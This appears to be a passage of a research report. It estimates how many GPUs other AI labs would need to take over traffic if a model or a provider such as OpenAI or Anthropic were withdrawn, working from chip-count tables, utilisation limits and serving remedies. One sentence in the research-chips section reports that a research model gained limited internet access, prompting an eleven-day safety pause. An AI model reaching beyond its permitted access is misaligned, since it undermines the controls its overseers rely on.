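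Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell during the year while GPU rents, according to Silicon Data, rose. Hosts can offset higher rents by getting more tokens from each GPU, as Z.ai did, so falling token prices are poor evidence that GPUs are easy to find.

### Tuning a new model

After renting GPUs, an operator still needs time to set up the model. Downloading GLM-5.2's 1.51 terabytes takes at least 20 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and more than three hours at 1 gigabit per second. Loading a model of this size onto the GPUs takes perhaps another 15 minutes. If the model is new, making it run efficiently can take weeks.

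*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked how throughput improved for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in late April. On Nvidia's B200 GPUs with public software, throughput rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt by 5 June, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. At 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the data centre's other power use, that is an increase from about 650 to 1,090 tokens per second per GPU. A company serving the model on the first day would have needed 1.7 times as many GPUs as the June figures imply for the same traffic. On the newer B300, throughput tripled in less than a week.

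Initial performance was much worse on AMD's MI355X, where each user got only one or two tokens per second on the first day, far too slow to use. Engineers then replaced slow general-purpose code with code written for the chip, and within about a month throughput had increased more than a hundredfold. AMD chips available in the first week would have added almost no capacity to serve this model.

A bad installation can also give wrong answers without obviously failing. For more than a week, Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, by default ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with code written for a smaller model. The program kept running but produced invalid text. Shan and colleagues found the fault and wrote the fix. Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, worked on Nvidia chips from the first day, so a company in a hurry would have done better with those.

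These delays matter less for a substitute that has been available for some time. Engineers had been tuning software for GLM-5 since February, and GLM-5.2 is similar enough that much of the work probably carried over. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2. A company preparing for a withdrawal could therefore install and test a well-supported open-weight model in advance, then switch to a newer version with little extra work.

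### Adding GPUs to a running service

A company that already runs its own models can expand faster. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta distributes requests to models that analyse posts and live video on its social networks. Once a new copy of a model had its GPUs, it typically took 136 to 159 seconds to load and start work. But expanding one fleet from 34 to 39 H100s took 27 minutes, and expanding it from 39 to 45 took 13 minutes, not counting staff review. Meta already had permission to use the extra GPUs, and each copy of the model ran on a single H100. Starting a model on eight GPUs rented from a provider the company has never used would take much longer.

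Cloud customers usually have a quota, which limits how much computing capacity they may use but does not guarantee that they will get it. Meta also sent some work to an outside provider under an on-demand quota, which, according to the paper, "reserves no hardware". Other customers drew on the same pool of chips. On three mornings in a row, the pool lost most of its capacity, and Meta's completed requests fell to between 1.6% and 3.3% of the usual rate, although its quota had not changed. The backlog grew to between 8 and 11.5 hours of normal work.

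A withdrawal would strain such a pool much more, because many displaced companies would try to use their quotas on the same day. A provider that had promised the same chips to several of them could serve only some. Reserved capacity is safer because customers pay for it whether or not they use it. Meta eventually moved the affected work to a tier with fewer refused requests.

A self-hosted service also needs the load shedding described earlier. When the researchers sent one A100 about twice the load it could handle and the server accepted every request, answers soon stopped arriving in time. With a limit on requests in progress, the GPU completed 8.64 requests per second, close to its maximum of 9.14. The limit was off by default in Meta's serving software, so a company setting up a substitute in a hurry could easily overlook it.

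### Letting work wait

Nobody is waiting for the results of Meta's requests, so the company can store the requests and run them when GPUs become free. Over three months, one model needed 25 H100s for its average load and 99 for its busiest hour. Meta served the load with at most 45 by running urgent requests first and making the others wait. In a comparison on the same traffic, this system needed 39 H100s, while its predecessor needed 68.

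A company that had lost its model could do the same with overnight analysis, document processing and other work without a close deadline. At the slow benchmark speed, the cluster in the billion-token example would need about 6 GPUs instead of 17 if all the work could wait for a quiet hour, so one eight-GPU server would be enough. A mix of urgent and routine work would need a number between 6 and 17.

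Waits can be long. During a four-day surge at Meta, the queue reached 32 million requests. The most urgent requests met their 30-minute target 99% of the time over the last three days, but about half of the requests in the two least urgent groups missed their targets of 12 and 24 hours.

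## Losing a whole provider: a worked estimate

A company that loses one model may be able to replace it with a few servers, but replacing a provider the size of OpenAI, which serves around a billion people, would take hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Although this has never happened, public estimates of the largest labs' computing power are good enough for a rough calculation.

### How much computing power each lab has

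Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the chips that five American labs were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, whether owned or rented. The world total comes from earlier work by Epoch AI.

| | Median, millions of H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
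| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Five labs together | 6.13 | |
| Operating worldwide | about 16 | |

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip count from the company's 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, assuming that its mix of GPUs followed Nvidia's sales. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gives almost the same result, 1.64 million chips.

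The estimate for Anthropic is less certain because it relies on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from OpenAI, a competitor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares that figure with the size of one Amazon campus in Indiana, which held about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic. For Google and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of the parent company's fleet the AI lab uses. Epoch AI estimates roughly half in both cases and admits that this involves guesswork.

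The world total is also approximate. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but installation takes time. If it takes one quarter, 16 million were in operation by then, and if it takes two, 12 million were.

The calculation uses the 2025 figures for all five labs, because more recent figures are not available for every lab and mixing dates would distort the shares. On 25 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still listed the September estimates as the latest for individual labs. The fleets have grown since the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and about 200,000 in Indiana. By the middle of the year, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e, excluding Colossus 1.

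### The share rule applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users. About 0.87 million H100e were therefore available to answer requests, and other services would have to replace that capacity. The other four labs had 4.38 million in total. If they also served users with half of their chips, which is an assumption, they had 2.19 million for serving. If all five labs were equally busy, the load on the remaining four would rise by

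$$\frac{0.87}{2.19} \approx 40\%$$

By the share rule, the remaining services can take over the traffic only if their utilisation at the busiest hour was at or below $u_{\max}/1.40$ before the loss, or about 71% of the safe maximum. With a safe maximum of 85%, the limit is 61%.

For Anthropic, the same steps give 0.60 million H100e lost and 2.47 million remaining. The remaining providers' load rises by 24%, which they can handle if their peak utilisation before the loss was at most 68%, or 81% of the safe maximum.

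If every lab uses the same fraction of its chips for serving, the fraction cancels out and only fleet size matters. But OpenAI's rivals may well have used less than half. Epoch AI believes that most of Anthropic's 2025 computing budget went to research and training. It also finds weak evidence in Google's accounts that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research, which would leave only 37% of its chips for serving. The next table keeps OpenAI at 50% and varies the serving share of all the other labs. The utilisation columns give the highest peak utilisation before the withdrawal at which the remaining labs could still take over the traffic.

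| Serving share of the other labs | OpenAI lost: extra load | Limit if safe maximum is 75% | Limit if safe maximum is 85% | Anthropic lost: extra load | Limit if safe maximum is 75% | Limit if safe maximum is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 45% | 51% | 20% | 63% | 71% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 57% | 22% | 61% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 54% | 61% | 24% | 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 28% | 58% | 66% | 27% | 59% | 67% |

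The loss of OpenAI becomes much harder to absorb if its rivals keep most of their chips for research. The share of chips used for serving has little effect on the estimate for losing Anthropic, because a lower share also means that Anthropic itself was serving less. The extra load from losing OpenAI also depends on the size of its fleet, and with the other labs' fleets at their median estimates and half their chips serving, it is 29% at the low end of the range for OpenAI's fleet and 50% at the high end.

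If all of OpenAI's load went to Google and Anthropic instead of spreading evenly, their load would rise by 63%, and they could cope only if they had been running at 52% of capacity or less. Programmers might move to even fewer providers, because in May 2026 Epoch AI thought that DeepMind looked behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents. If a third of OpenAI's load were coding and all of it moved to Anthropic, Anthropic's load would rise by about half.

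Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, which the estimate probably leaves out. They may add up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, or 0.44 million H100e. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Microsoft could perhaps keep offering the models and take on some of OpenAI's users. If a government ordered the models withdrawn everywhere, Microsoft's customers would need a substitute too. But Microsoft could run another model on the same chips, so these customers would not necessarily add to the load on other providers.

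### How busy the other labs are

The outcome depends on utilisation, which the labs do not publish and Epoch AI does not estimate. 22V Research (2026) assumes 60% for Anthropic in an investment note but offers no evidence. If that were the average for every lab, and demand varied as little as DeepSeek's node count did, peak utilisation would be 74%. Losing OpenAI would then push the remaining labs to 103% at the busiest hour, so they would have to refuse some requests. In an average hour they would be at 84%, just within the safe maximum. If Anthropic were lost instead, the remaining labs would be at 92% at the busiest hour and 74% in an average hour.

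The labs were probably busier than that for much of 2026. Anthropic was rationing use at peak hours in March, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by rough measures, was growing about tenfold.

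By the end of 2026, losing Anthropic may be as serious as losing OpenAI. Outside forecasts quoted by Epoch AI give each company 5–6 gigawatts by then, roughly four times OpenAI's 2025 computing power. Suppose both companies reach that level, Google and Meta triple their fleets in line with the world total, and SpaceXAI stays at 1.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would then each have about 31% of the five labs' computing power. If every lab used the same share of its computing power to serve users, losing either company would raise the others' load by 44%. Recent spending also suggests the two are close in size. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in the whole year.

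### How large the shortage would be

To compare the possible remedies, suppose every lab uses half of its chips to serve users, was running those chips at 80% of capacity at the busiest hour before the loss, and can safely run them at up to 85%. At peak, the five labs' users then needed the full capacity of 2.45 million H100e. Serving the same users at 85% utilization takes 2.88 million H100e. Without OpenAI, the other four labs have 2.19 million available, which leaves a shortfall of 0.69 million.

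| | OpenAI lost | Anthropic lost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving capacity lost, millions of H100e | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Shortage at the busiest hour, millions of H100e | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Shortage as a share of the other labs' research and training chips | 32% | 17% |
| Shortage as a share of all chips outside the five labs | 7% | 4% |
| Cut in everyone's use that would close the gap | 24% | 14% |

The world has far more chips than the remaining labs would need, but many are already in use for other work or controlled by others, and redeploying them would take time.

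### Research and training chips

The remaining labs' own research chips are probably the quickest reserve to use. The labs already have access to these chips, a working model to put on them and staff who know how to run it. The same type of chip can also handle both training and serving. Anthropic says it uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause was for safety, so it is not evidence that the idle chips served users. But it shows that a leading lab will delay its most important work for eleven days when the reason is serious enough.

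Moving chips to serving has better precedents. DeepSeek did it every morning. At Colossus 1, chips built to train one lab's models were switched to serving another lab's users, probably within weeks. None of the five American labs seems to have published an account of an emergency transfer, so how fast they could do it is uncertain.

Stopping the big training runs alone might not free enough chips. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the other labs are similar, freeing a third of their research chips could mean cancelling experiments across the company. Researchers would object, and a lab that gave up more chips than its rivals would risk falling behind.

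A lab also has a commercial reason to move chips, since millions of its biggest competitor's customers would suddenly be looking for a new provider. It would probably do so for customers who pay well and leave free users waiting. A government that wanted wider coverage would have to pay for it or order it.

Even if labs are willing, some technical work remains. A training cluster may lack the storage that coding agents need for their caches, and the websites and login systems in front of the models need more capacity too. Spreading requests over different chips also takes software that a lab cannot write in a week. Anthropic told investors that its system for distributing work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

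### The lost provider's own chips

Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, own almost all of the chips OpenAI uses. These chips total 1.74 million H100e, counting both serving and research, which is two and a half times the shortage in the example. Most are Nvidia GPUs, which nearly every AI company can use.

The legal position could delay the chips' return to use. OpenAI reportedly rents chips mostly on long contracts. If it were insolvent, the cloud companies might have to wait for a court or an administrator before renting the chips to someone else. If it were solvent but under an order not to offer its models, it would still hold the contracts. It could run an open-weight model for its customers, sublet the chips or use them for research, if the order allowed.

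Microsoft could avoid much of the delay by loading Claude onto GPUs that OpenAI had given up and selling access to its existing customers. It already hosts Claude on its cloud, as Amazon and Google do on theirs, so it would not need to find another model developer to rent the GPUs. Anthropic would have to agree, and Microsoft might prefer to keep the chips for its own products. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus lists the risk that any of its three main cloud suppliers could put their own needs first, since they compete with Anthropic.

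Anthropic's chips would be harder to reuse. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, Trainium2 chips made up about 0.54 million of its 1.19 million H100e, and Anthropic was by far the largest outside customer for those chips. Another lab would have to adapt its software before using them. Amazon could run open-weight models on them sooner if it had already prepared the software. Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs made up the other 0.65 million H100e. That is more than the shortage of 0.41 million, although the TPUs would be most useful to Google, which has the most experience with them.

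### Chips outside the five labs

If 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, almost 10 million of them were outside the five labs. If the total was 12 million, about 6 million were outside. The shortage after losing OpenAI would equal 7% of this outside capacity in the first case and 12% in the second.

These chips are already in use. Smaller AI companies and companies that host open-weight models use some of them. Other chips generate images and sound, control robots, or choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's figures imply that Meta used more than 0.8 million H100e outside its AI lab, mainly for recommendations. Meta says its recommendation systems help grow an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so it would need a very good reason to interrupt them.

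The obstacles differ by owner:

- **Contracts.** A cloud company cannot take chips from one paying customer to serve another. It can offer only chips that are free or that it rented out on terms allowing it to take them back.
- **Memory and connections.** A GPU that runs a small recommendation model by itself may lack the fast links to its neighbours that a large language model needs.
- **Software.** Chips from Huawei, Amazon or AMD need their own code, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did on AMD's.
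- **Location.** Many of the chips are in China, and a Western hospital or bank may be unable to send its data there.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Two of them own labs that would take in OpenAI's users, and the other three rent chips to OpenAI or Anthropic. These five companies could therefore make the largest decisions. In an emergency, a government would have only a few companies to call, but any that refused would be hard to replace.

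Anthropic's third quarter shows roughly how much computing power a company can buy within months. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which was the main reason its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Google has agreed to rent GPUs worth about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e per hour. At that price, $5 billion would rent about 500,000 H100e for a quarter.

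That is most of the shortage in the OpenAI example, but another 500,000 might not be available in a crisis. The SpaceX leases, with their 90-day notice period, may account for much of the $5 billion. Anthropic was also one buyer in a normal market. After the loss of OpenAI, several large companies would be bidding for the same chips in the same week.

If new chips triple the remaining labs' fleets in a year, the fleets grow by 40% in under four months. That would be enough to absorb OpenAI's load if demand from the labs' existing users stayed the same, but demand is growing even faster than the fleets, so those users would already need the new chips.

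### Serving less, or serving smaller models

In the example, the remaining labs could close the gap without more chips if everyone used AI 24% less at the busiest hour. After the loss of Anthropic, a 14% cut would be enough. Much work can wait until the evening, so part of the cut would only be a delay.

But a provider is unlikely to spread the cut evenly. If the four remaining labs fully protected their existing customers, they would have room for only 16% of OpenAI's load, or 26% of Anthropic's if Anthropic were the provider lost. The displaced users would face a severe shortage, while existing customers would notice little.

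Those percentages also show how much essential work the other labs could take on immediately. If hospitals, emergency services, banks and the people who maintain critical software made up less than 16% of OpenAI's load, the remaining labs could serve them without taking capacity from their own customers. Nobody has published that share. The labs also can't easily recognise essential work, because a request from a hospital may look the same as one from an advertising agency. They know which plan each customer pays for, but that is a poor guide to importance. Customers with essential uses would therefore need to arrange priority with a second provider beforehand.

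The remaining labs could take on much more of a lost provider's work if they served its users with smaller models. According to Epoch AI's study of a possible compute crunch, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Kimi's price is close to cost. That would make GPT-5.5 about 3.75 times as expensive to run. If OpenAI's users all moved to a model as cheap to run as Kimi K2.6 and used the same number of tokens, the remaining labs would have room for 59% of OpenAI's work instead of 16%. They could take all of it if they also moved 6% of their own customers' work to the smaller model.

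Many users would see a moderate drop in quality. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, close to GPT-5's level in August 2025 and eight points below GPT-5.5. Most people were using weaker models a year earlier. Someone writing a letter would lose little, but a company whose agents had only just become reliable enough to work unsupervised might have to stop using them.

Some of the largest customers could replace Claude using their own chips. Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion Claude tokens in 30 days, according to figures collected by Thompson (2026), or about 2 trillion a day. That is ten times the traffic reported for Fable 5 on OpenRouter. If Claude disappeared, Meta could use a small part of its own fleet to run its own model or an open-weight one for its staff. This would leave more capacity at Anthropic's rivals for customers who have no chips.

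### When the data centres go dark too

The share rule already excludes the lost provider's chips, so shutting down its data centres does not change the 40% or the 24%. But it does remove the reserve of rented chips, which might otherwise return to service within weeks. If all of OpenAI's chips shut down, the world would lose 11% of its operating AI computing power.

Shutting down a shared data center to stop one lab's model could also take chips away from the labs expected to absorb its traffic. By mid-2026, the two Colossus sites in and around Memphis held about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI and Anthropic were both using the sites, and Google's lease there was due to begin in October.

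A provider can lose much of its computing power if a single site shuts down. The Indiana campus had about two fifths of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. If it went offline, Anthropic would still have its models and customers but might have to ration computing power for both serving and research. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since the launch of Colossus 1. As sites grow, an emergency shutdown of one is more likely to also stop services that nobody meant to stop.

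### When several providers' models are withdrawn together

A government might withdraw several companies' models at once if they shared a dangerous ability or a flaw. With half of every lab's chips serving and a safe maximum of 85%, the share rule gives these results if the chips go out of service as well:

| Providers lost | Extra load on the rest | Highest earlier peak utilisation |
|---|---|---|
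| OpenAI | 40% | 61% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 92% | 44% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 280% | 22% |

No company that watches its costs would run its serving chips at 22% of capacity in the busiest hour. Even if Meta and SpaceXAI stopped all their research, they could take over the other three providers' traffic only if their own chips had been running at less than half of capacity at peak.

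An order against the models alone would be much easier to absorb, because the three companies would keep 4.5 million H100e. They could go back to older models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, or run open-weight ones. The quality of the permitted models would then limit the service they could offer.

Epoch AI has estimated how much the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran an open-weight model like Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch adjusted its calculation to fit 111 test runs on real hardware.

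| Tokens in each prompt | Output tokens per second, all GB200 and GB300 chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion |

Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates that all providers together currently process about 5 billion tokens per second. That figure includes both input and output, so the chips could probably handle all of it if prompts were short or medium in length. The comparison uses a three-month average and assumes that the chips do no other work, so there would be less spare capacity at busy times. Still, it suggests that the world has enough hardware for a good open-weight model to take over most ordinary chat and office use.

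Coding agents are the likely exception because their prompts are so long. Epoch AI estimates that if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 0.2 billion and 4 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000-token prompts, the same chips could deliver only 0.5 billion. Caching would raise that figure, since Epoch AI's model treats each request as new. But agents would still be the first thing to ration if every leading model disappeared at once.

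### Why token totals are a poor measure of load

Comparing providers by the number of tokens they handle would be simpler, but the same number of tokens can require very different numbers of GPUs. Thompson records that Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 107 trillion a day. Based on throughputs from two earlier cases, this would take about 250,000 GPUs at the rate of DeepSeek's service in February 2025, or about 5 million at the rate SemiAnalysis measured for GLM-5 with long prompts and fast answers.

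One reason for the difference is that "processed" tokens include both output and input, which takes much less computing per token, and Google does not report the proportions. When a company publishes only a total, Thompson assumes three input tokens for every output token, which would mean about 300 million output tokens per second for Google. Epoch AI assumes eight to one and gets about 130 million.

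The number of chips needed to produce a given number of output tokens depends on prompt length and model size. In Epoch AI's table, the same chips produce 40 times as many output tokens with short prompts as with long ones. Google writes summaries for huge numbers of searches and may use a small model for most of them. A million tokens of search summaries could therefore need far fewer chips than a million tokens from a large model working on a program.

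Token totals can also rise without more people using the service. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. Google's total probably also includes unknown amounts of images, video and sound.

Most of Google's tokens also come from its own products. In April, customers' programs sent about 23 trillion tokens a day directly to its models, roughly a fifth of the total Google reported a month later. If Google's models were withdrawn, its search engine could stop showing AI summaries, and no other provider would need chips to produce them.

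Thompson estimates that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the largest provider by token count at the end of 2025, generating about 15.75 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance is not one of the five labs. Applying the share rule to token counts would imply that losing ByteDance would strain the world's AI services more than losing OpenAI.

H100-equivalents are only a rough measure of load too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips and software therefore serve more agents for the same number of H100-equivalents. If OpenAI's chips were newer than its rivals', the rivals would need more than 0.87 million H100-equivalents of their own to replace its serving capacity.
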